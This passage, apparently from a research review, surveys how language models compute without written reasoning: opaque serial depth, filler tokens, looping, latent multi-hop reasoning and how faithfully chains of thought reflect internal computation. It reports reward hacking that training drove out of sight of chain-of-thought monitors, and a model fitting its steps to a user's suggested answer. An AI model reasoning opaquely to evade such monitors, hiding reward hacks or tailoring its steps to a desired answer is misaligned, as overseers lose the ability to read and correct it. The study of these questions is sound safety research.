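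Merging still takes one more round each time the chain doubles in length. Pfau and colleagues give composing permutations, or tracking objects through a series of shuffles, as an example of a problem that a transformer can't solve in a fixed number of layers. That claim depends on TC⁰ being smaller than the next class up, which is also a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, the number of rounds grows slowly. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, and ten rounds would cover 1,000 shuffles. For a network with dozens of layers, the number of cases may be a more serious obstacle than the number of rounds.

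A model that built tables would leave different traces from one that followed the derivation, because the tables would contain many values that never occur in the real calculation. DeepSeek V3 probably computed the ordinary intermediate result on the equations that Brauer and colleagues used, since they could read that value, but the model could also have been running a shortcut at the same time.

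### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much a model can do before it writes anything, but it isn't clear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design. Instead, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah count simple operations in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They break the network into a circuit whose operations each take at most two numbers, and define the model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two, then one.

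Filler adds slightly to this measure. Attention sums over positions, and a longer sum has a greater depth. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Adding 100 dots to a prompt of 100 tokens raises the bound from about 11,455 to 11,475, or by less than 0.2 per cent. The extra operations only complete a longer sum and don't give the model another layer to work in.

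Sheffield and colleagues, at the research group Redwood Research, give a formula for standard transformers in general:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

A standard transformer with DeepSeek V3's 61 layers and $d$ = 7,168 components in its residual stream would have an opaque serial depth of about 4,700 on a text of 200 tokens. If the model had written 100 of those tokens as reasoning steps, the longest chain of operations would be about 470,000, but the opaque serial depth would still be about 4,700, because a person could read a token at the end of each pass. No open-source model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000.

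These are upper bounds, since a cleverer circuit might compute the same function with less depth. Both groups also limit the circuit's size. Without a limit, a gigantic lookup table, the extreme form of computing every case, could replate almost any calculation. The measure also doesn't show how a model uses the depth it has. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version so that a company can calculate it before training begins, and it doesn't account for whether training later makes the written steps hard to follow.

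Looping raises opaque serial depth far more than filler does. A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it produces each token, and each repetition lengthens the path. *Looped Transformers* (2026) says that filler expands the workspace while looping adds sequential depth. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses looping. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Filler would lengthen the path in a looped model if early repetitions could read what later repetitions had stored at previous positions. The limit on path length does not apply to models that feed their final vectors back into the first layer.

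A model can write out a longer chain of steps without using words. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a reserved set of tokens that had no meaning before training. To a person, the output looks like filler, with labels such as C, AE and F. But the model chooses each token and reads it back in at the first layer, so the string can support a chain much longer than one pass allows. The models performed about as well as with ordinary written reasoning on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and multi-step questions, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The string can set out steps in order, as a written derivation does, but people can't read it. Sheffield and colleagues count all of it as opaque because its tokens don't come from human language.

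## The order of intermediate results within a single pass

When a model answers with no filler or written steps, any chain of dependent steps has to run through successive layers. But the model could instead take a shortcut or add up many weak clues in parallel, and the evidence about which it does varies by type of task.

### Chains of two facts

Completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the middle entity, and neither the question nor the answer mentions him. Several groups, including Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found signs of hidden reasoning on questions like this. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, then traced where in the network this reasoning happens.

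They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and discarded any that a model could answer with part of the question missing. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it had probably linked the song to her directly. To read the activations, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, they count him as readable in that vector.

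In all six models tested, the middle entity became readable at the end of "Imagine" before the answer became readable at the final word, "is". The average gap was between 4 and 9 layers. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the middle entity became readable at layer 27 on average and the answer at layer 31. In at least 78 per cent of the correctly answered questions, relevant information was also detected passing from the first position to the second, mostly in the middle layers.

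This looks like the diagonal layout, in which the second step is further right and higher up than the first, but the model may instead take both steps in the same column and then copy the answer across. Liu and colleagues used the same readout and also looked for the answer at the subject, the entity that the chain starts from. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to two-link questions became readable there at layer 5.2 on average, just after the middle entity at layer 4.6, but it became readable at the final word only at layer 10.1. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the subject, so the subject's column has the information needed for both steps. Zahedi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about Gemma. However, the gap between the middle entity and the answer at the subject is too small to establish their order, and in GPT-J-6B, an older model, the answer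 came first by about half a layer.

Models often fail on these two-step questions even when they know both facts separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first step can finish so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they copied a vector from a deeper layer back into a shallower one at the same position and let the model continue. This gives the model more layers to work with, as writing out the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", would. Depending on the model and position, it corrected the answers to between 32 and 66 per cent of the failed questions.

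That range probably overstates how many failures come from having too few layers. A question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. Still, the result is consistent with the limit on path length.

### Tasks that combine two rules

In the masking experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that models pick up the two rules of a task such as "take the opposite, then capitalise" at different depths. Picking up a rule from examples isn't the same as applying it, so they also studied how models represent and use the rules. Their 15 tasks included naming a river's country in French and giving the first letter of the last word in a list. The prompts contained five examples, which showed the final answers but not the intermediate results.

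In one experiment, researchers tested whether a model represents each rule separately. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over 100 prompts for a two-step task, then inserted the average into a prompt for just one of the steps, with no examples. If the model then gave the opposite of a word, the average must have contained the rule for opposites. A score of 0 meant the insertion didn't help, and 1 meant it helped as much as real examples would.

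The mean score over six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66, but in every task one rule scored at least 0.88 and the other at most 0.49. For example, the rule for opposites scored 0.92, while the capitalisation rule from the same prompts scored 0.24. The weaker rule was the first in some tasks and the second in others. Each score also came from whichever layer worked best, so the experiment is better evidence that models represent some rules separately than that they apply them in order.

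The logit lens gives more direct evidence of order. When the task was to name a country's capital in lower case, the ordinary spelling peaked in the middle layers, and the lower-case spelling overtook it a few layers later. This is the right order, but "Paris" and "paris" are nearly the same answer. The later layers may only have adjusted the spelling of an answer the model had already computed, which is a much smaller step than looking up a second fact.

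### Swapping a concept the model never writes

A stronger test is to change the middle concept and see whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens defines a direction in the residual stream. To swap one concept for another, they exchanged the amounts of the two directions:

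$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_1 \;\; v_2\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions for the two concepts, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ contains the amount of each direction in $h$. The function $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then $h'$ contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and nothing else in the vector changes. This exchange changed the model's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6.

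On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at different depths, and found that the swap of the middle concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the swap of the answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", and the first swap had inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

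They also built a representation of each middle concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance could be expressed with 25 lens directions, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the change from spreading back into the lens directions. For these questions, then, the part of the vector that corresponds to words matters most for the next step. This is some evidence that hidden steps can resemble written ones in format as well as in order.

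### Chained arithmetic

A question with one intermediate concept shows little about order, so Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", which has two intermediate values, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. The lens detected none of the three numbers in roughly the first third of the network, and then all three rose through its rankings together. They separated about 71 per cent of the way through the network, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

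To test whether the model used these values at those depths, they edited one layer at a time. They took the average activation over prompts where the first sum was some other number $v$, subtracted the average where it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream. They did the same for the other two values:

| Value replaced with $v$ | Matching answer | Where the edit worked |
|---|---|---|
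| 21 | $2v + 7$ | At about 71 per cent of the depth |
| 42 | $v + 7$ | At about 79 per cent |
| 49 | $v$ | In the last few layers |

Replacing 21 in deeper layers had no effect, as we would expect if the model had already used it. Swapping lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 provided further evidence. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If these numbers had only been candidates for the output, both swaps should have favoured 63.

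The hidden calculation still differs from a written one. Sonnet 4.5 seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single concept, "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70. The lens also shows 21 already computed, without the addition that produced it, and swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers has almost no effect. The three results appear in the last token's column, as in the right-hand layout of the earlier drawing. But the column at the closing bracket could already have computed 21, because it has access to both numbers.

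In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. At a fragment of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively deeper layers, and after that the next fragment to be copied. The steps appeared in order at a single token position, though the token itself was unrelated to the calculation.

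### Answers that appear before their steps

Longer chains of facts produce the clearest evidence against depth order. Liu and colleagues used questions with up to four links and kept those where the model answered both the full question and every separate fact correctly. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found these averages for the first layer at which each entity became readable:

| Links in the question | First middle entity, at the subject | Answer, at the final word |
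|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The last row shows the inversion mentioned earlier, with the answer readable before the first middle entity. Filtering out unreliable readings didn't remove the inversion. In GPT-J-6B, the answer to four-link questions still appeared after the first middle entity, at layer 9.5 compared with 5.4. But at the final word, the answer appeared before any of the middle entities.

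They attribute this to the model recalling facts as it processes successive words, as well as through successive layers. By the final word, the question may make some answers likely even if the model hasn't identified every entity in the chain. A question that ends by asking for a continent, for example, has only a few possible answers. They compare this early recall to intuition because it can influence the final answer without being one of the steps that lead to it.

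The choice of questions may strengthen this effect. Llama 3 8B got 59 per cent of four-link questions wrong and 41 per cent of two-link questions wrong, counting only questions for which it could state every fact separately. It is more likely to succeed on questions that are easy to guess, and being able to state the facts separately doesn't show that it used them to answer. Biran and colleagues' check, which removes part of the question, would catch more of these guesses.

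Patchscopes can also make an entity seem to appear at an earlier layer than it does. The copied vector passes through the remaining layers of the second run, and those layers can look up facts too. If a vector from layer 4 leads the model to write the answer, the original run may have had only the information needed to produce that answer at layer 4, not the answer itself. This problem also affects the layer numbers in *Hopping Too Late*, but it matters more here because the case for an inversion depends on differences of one or two layers.

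Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early signal affects the answer. They added noise to the subject in one run, then copied activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J-6B, copying activations in the shallow layers of the last few words lowered the probability of the correct answer more than copying them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of links. In Llama 3 8B, where the inversion is clearest, the last words mattered much less than the subject, so the early signal seems to matter least in that model. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-J-6B sometimes takes shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that Llama 3 8B computes the answer before the steps.

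### Inside a single sum

Even when a model computes 21 before 42, it may not reach either number by the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied prompts with one operation, such as "226 − 68 =". On paper, this subtraction takes several steps, including borrowing from the tens. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the final position, where the multilayer perceptrons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. A linear probe could recover the answer accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

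About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to account for most of the model's success. Many of them follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24, for instance, responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the inputs is in a certain range. Each rule raises the scores of many numbers, but the rules overlap on the correct one, 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind and found similar results in three other models.

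These contributions can be added in any order, although some neurons prepare information for later layers to use. No step corresponds to borrowing a ten. This doesn't conflict with the order found in chained arithmetic, because every prompt here contained only one operation. These findings do suggest that a result may form gradually over many layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings that Gurnee and colleagues grouped with 21 included near misses such as 26 and 29. A later operation might start from a rough value before the exact one is ready, which might partly explain why 21, 42 and 49 first rise through the rankings together.

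### Work without nameable steps

A model can also use information without representing it in a form the Jacobian lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues gave passages in Spanish to Sonnet 4.5 and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on that direction.

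In a second test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length and broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked the model for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently keep track of the same quantity in two forms, only one of which can be read as a word.

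Numbers in a prompt may often be in the less readable form. In a test where the prompt named a country and asked for its capital, language or another fact, swapping the country gave the new country's answer in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping number words worked in none of 48. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the lens directions, or those directions don't match how it represents small numbers. In the chained sum, swaps also failed on 4 and 17, which were in the prompt, but worked on the computed values 21 and 42.

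The lens directions also account for only a small part of what a model represents. In the layers where the lens works, a typical position has about 25 active directions, and they never explain more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. Variance doesn't measure importance, as the swaps of middle concepts showed. Removing the strongest lens directions also brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

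A single layer seems to hold few unrelated concepts at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of the earlier words were visible at a given comma across all the relevant layers, but only one or two in any single layer. Calculations also seem to crowd out other content. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying text, tokens where one of these appeared also showed the other only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. A model with several intermediate values to hold may therefore have to spread them over different layers or positions.

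### How general depth order is

Depth order is common, but it isn't a general rule for how models reach answers:

| Type of task | Are the steps depth-ordered? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked facts | Usually | Strong, because swapping the middle concept redirects most answers |
| Chained arithmetic | Yes, from one result to the next | Strong for the expression tested, little known about others |
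| Two rules learnt from examples | Probably | Moderate, because some of the second steps only change spelling |
| Three or four linked facts | Unclear | Weak in both directions, from two small models |
| One arithmetic operation | Not in the way a written method is | Strong for sums with two numbers |
| Continuing a text or breaking lines | No readable steps to put in order | Strong that the answer doesn't depend on the lens directions tested |

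In both of the first two types, the model has to pass a result to whatever operation the question specifies. It can't use a fixed routine, because a spider might come up in a question about legs, eyes or webs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use the lens directions for this kind of work, but can't yet predict which tasks will need them.

For longer chains of facts, the most useful next experiment would be to swap the first intermediate entity in a large model. If the model follows the chain, the answer should change to match, and the swap should stop affecting the answer at an earlier layer than a swap of the second or third entity. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it another way, regardless of when the entities become readable.

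## How closely written reasoning follows the computation beneath it

To compare hidden computation with a written chain of thought, we need to know whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer. Sometimes they do, but in other cases the model could have given the same answer before writing the first step. The steps may look equally clear and correct either way, so reading them isn't enough to tell which happened.

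The table separates rationales by the part they play in producing the answer:

| Kind of rationale | When the model reaches its answer | Effect of altering a written step |
|---|---|---|
| Used | After the steps, by working from them | The answer changes to match |
| Written after the fact | Before the steps, although they come first on the page | Usually none, unless the model chose the steps to lead to that answer |
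| Given on request | Before anyone asks for an explanation | None, because the answer is already on the page |

### When the written steps do the work

Models most clearly use their written reasoning in calculations too long for them to do without writing. When the small model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned had to answer directly, it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, its accuracy was nearly perfect. To test whether the model used the numbers it wrote, they changed one number in a finished solution, deleted everything after it and had the model complete the rest. They counted a success when the result followed correctly from the altered number.

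They also ran this test on a puzzle in which the model has to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each square, the model writes the best total so far, which is the square's number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left. If the top row is 15, 5 and the next row is 41, 61, the totals are 15, 20, 56 and 117. Changing the written 56 to 50 should turn 117 into 111.

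The model passed more often on grids than on multiplication, but the grid test is easier to pass by accident. For example, changing the 20 to 29 leaves the last total at 117, because 56 is still the larger neighbour, so a model that ignored the change would still pass. The largest group of multiplication failures came from shortcuts like the one described earlier for multiplying by 1.

In another experiment on grids, Zhu and colleagues had the model store each total as a single vector and trained linear probes to read the next total before the model produced it. The probes failed in the early layers and improved rapidly around layer 20 of 28. This fits the earlier picture of written steps, although the early layers could have held the total in a form the probes missed.

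In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues damaged Sonnet 4.5's internal workspace, the set of word-like directions that the Jacobian lens detects. They removed the ten most active of these directions at every position, across a band of layers, and tested the model on fourteen tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The damage hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace.

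That interpretation is plausible, but the design of the experiment may have increased the contrast. Gurnee and colleagues spared any word among the undamaged model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the model's output. Suppose a problem requires the intermediate value 21. When the model is about to write "21", that token is among its likely next tokens, so the procedure spares it. A model that has to answer at once still needs 21 but isn't about to write it, so the procedure is likely to remove it. The result still supports the view that writing turns an intermediate value into output that the model can then read, but it doesn't show that the model can produce each written step without its workspace.

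### When the answer comes first

On easier questions, a model may have its answer long before stating it in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two large models that write long chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The study used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

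They tried to predict each model's final choice from the part of the reasoning it had written so far, in three ways:

- A probe read the activations at all the positions up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and prompted the model to choose an option at once.
- A monitor, here another language model, read the text and either named the answer that the reasoning had settled on or reported that there wasn't one yet.

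If the probe and the forced answer are right much earlier than the monitor, the model could have answered before its text showed a conclusion. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. To measure it, they compared how quickly the accuracy of each method rose as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means that they rose together:

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
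|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 showed a clear difference between easy and hard questions. On the easy set, the probe was accurate from the start and had little room to improve, while the monitor became accurate only as more text appeared. On the hard set, both started near chance and improved at about the same rate. Equal rates of improvement give a score of zero, but so would a constant lead for the probe, so the low starting point matters as much as the score. The difference was less clear for GPT-OSS. Its scores on hard questions were about half those on easy ones, so its text still lagged behind what the probe could detect.

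On the easy questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 responses. This suggests that the early predictions in those responses didn't reflect just a hunch that the model then checked in writing. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probability started above 90 per cent and didn't change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

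These methods show that the answer was available early, which is a little weaker than showing that the model had already computed it. Forced answering gives the model a few more passes to work out the answer, and the probe, like the tuned lens, may show a conclusion before the model has reached it. The distinction matters less for recall questions, because one pass may be enough to retrieve the fact, and the written steps are unnecessary either way.

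Written reasoning can also overturn an answer that looks settled. In another question, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the command "print tuple[0]" would output in Python 3, where the command is no longer valid. The model at first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model brought up the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed. If the researchers had looked only at the earlier steps, they might have classed the rest of the reasoning as performance.

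Boppana and colleagues estimated how much of the text the models needed by stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95 per cent kept 97 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's original performance and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of performance and saved half the tokens. Even on hard questions, much of the text seems to come after the part that helps the model answer.

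A question's difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the final answer to an MMLU-Redux question was harder to predict at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. A small model can therefore use written reasoning on a question that a large model could answer without it. This agrees with a common argument for monitoring written reasoning, cited in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, that models may misdescribe their reasoning on simple problems but often have to write it out on complex ones.

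Signs of doubt in the text are only a rough guide to the computation beneath it. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0 per cent of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the others. The timing was much less consistent. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this pattern disappeared on hard questions. In GPT-OSS, such remarks tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the number of steps examined, so a sentence such as "wait, let me check" can't be matched to a particular internal change.

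One case suggests that a model can choose its steps to suit an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal features that contributed to individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model, which can't calculate that cosine in a single pass, worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The correct answer is 3, because the true cosine is about 0.755.

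As with the essay grader, the written steps probably did affect the final answer, since the next line multiplied the cosine by 5. To detect the problem, researchers have to trace the cosine back to its source, a number that the derivation never mentions.

### Explanations given on request

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 does not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model. One path estimated the size of the sum, while a parallel path worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Later features combined a total somewhere in the nineties with a last digit of 5 to produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

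In the carrying method, the tens can't be finished until the ones have produced a carry. In the model's method, the approximate path and the last-digit path don't depend on each other. Their results are combined only after both, so the method still has some order across the model's layers, but no step corresponds to writing down a 5 and carrying a 1.

Other models also add without following the school method. Llama 3 8B, as described earlier, combines many overlapping rules about ranges of numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix, and they propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. In a simplified picture of how this could work, the digits 0 to 9 lie around a circle, and moving 9 places on from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 6 + 9, without a separate carry.

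Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, an addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. The module also handles calendar questions, such as which month comes six months after August. It doesn't appear to count through the months to reach February, as a person might, though a model asked to explain its answer might well write out that count.

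The model had already written 95 when it gave the carrying explanation, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer and was not a fabricated chain of thought. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learnt to explain sums from text written by people, but learnt to do them by predicting the next token. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the method. The case is good evidence against relying on a model's description of its own methods, but much weaker evidence about steps that a model writes before it answers. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have read the carry back in and used it, as Zhu and colleagues' model did.

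### When training pulls text and behaviour apart

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The model could reduce the penalty by avoiding reward hacking or by no longer mentioning it.

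Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the features of solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

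Suppose the model produced 100 hacks in some number of attempts at the start, and the 26 per cent rise means it produced 126 in the same number of attempts at the end. The hacks it didn't mention would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61 per cent drop in terminology would therefore reflect shorter or vaguer mentions rather than a complete absence of them.

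In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. However, this evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google also measured text and behaviour rather than activations, so the results don't show whether the model kept representing its shortcuts internally in the same way.

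The resulting text doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table at the start of this section, because a model that stops mentioning a shortcut may still write other steps and work from them. Altering one of those steps could change the answer, even though the text leaves out the decision that mattered most. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward. Exposure alone doesn't show that the model's reasoning changed as it did in Google's run.

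### What a mismatch can mean

A model's rationale can differ from its hidden computation even when the rationale is written out in full, as in the 36 + 59 example. To find out whether hidden computation resembles written reasoning, researchers therefore have to compare it with steps that the model writes and then uses to reach its answer. They also need to check where those steps came from, because of cases like the cosine example.

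Even when a model uses its written reasoning, the text leaves out most of the computation. "6 + 9 = 15" records a result that later steps can use, but not how the model's layers got from 6 and 9 to 15. They might have computed the last digit separately, rotated an internal representation of the numbers, or done something else. A written derivation can therefore be accurate about which values the model used, and in what order, without showing how it computed each one. We can reasonably look for a resemblance only between the written intermediate values and the hidden ones.

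Written reasoning could improve a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't rely on the steps. When DeepSeek-R1 goes through four options for the third time, the words may contribute nothing while the extra tokens allow more computation, much as filler dots would. Experiments with filler can test for this benefit separately.

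## Whether filler positions do work on the question

The first tests of filler in commercial language models found no benefit. Brauer and colleagues recount that in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots without improving accuracy. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't improve in other tests that year either. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on one set of school-level maths problems but didn't improve on most other tasks, and nobody had a good explanation. Pfau and colleagues then trained small models to use dots, but the models needed a lot of guidance to learn this.

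### Gains without special training

Several newer models benefit from filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems, mostly from middle-school contests. The model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer each problem immediately. It got 45 per cent right without filler and 51 per cent when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tries. Writing out its steps helped the model far more, raising its score to 91 per cent.

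The content of the filler made little difference here. Accuracy was 50 per cent with rows of ellipses and 51 per cent with lorem ipsum placeholder text. The gain was larger on computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, where counting to 100 raised accuracy from 47 to 59 per cent. Counting to 1,000 raised it only to 56 per cent. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that filler may help only with that part.

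The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", which might have encouraged it to try harder. Greenblatt therefore varied the wording:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
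| The description, but no filler | 45.8% |

The description made almost no difference, so the gain came from the filler itself.

Repeating the problem worked about as well as adding filler. Opus 4.5 also reached 51 per cent when the prompt stated each competition problem five times, and 60 per cent on the arithmetic when it stated each problem ten times. The copies aren't filler in the sense used here, because they carry information about the question. But the columns of a second copy, like those of filler, can use the whole question.

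Many models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed no significant improvement with filler on either set of problems. Gemini 3 Pro improved on the competition problems with filler, but its accuracy on the arithmetic fell from 53 to 32 per cent. Repeating the problem instead raised it to 68 per cent. Testers cannot completely switch off this model's reasoning, so the drop may have more to do with the testing method than with arithmetic.

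In a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used chains of facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The questions were designed so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. Counting to 300 had these effects:

| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
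| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

No model did much better than chance on four linked facts. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's response to make reasoning less likely, and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would inflate its scores. Opus 4 doesn't have this problem, so its gain on two linked facts is more reliable.

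The gains also level off. *Preliminary Explorations on Latent Side Task Uplift* measured how many arithmetic operations a problem could have before Opus 4.5 got it wrong half the time. Repeating a phrase as filler raised that number by at most about 0.8 operations. The post reports no further benefit once the filler took up 5 per cent of the model's context window, or about 10,000 tokens. We would expect this if filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more layers.

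### Facts and equations in open models

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose public weights let researchers inspect their activations. Two of their four kinds of problem were the equations and the sums of two atomic numbers described earlier. In the other two, the models had to recall a number and add a given number to it ("What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"), or recall a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.

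| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
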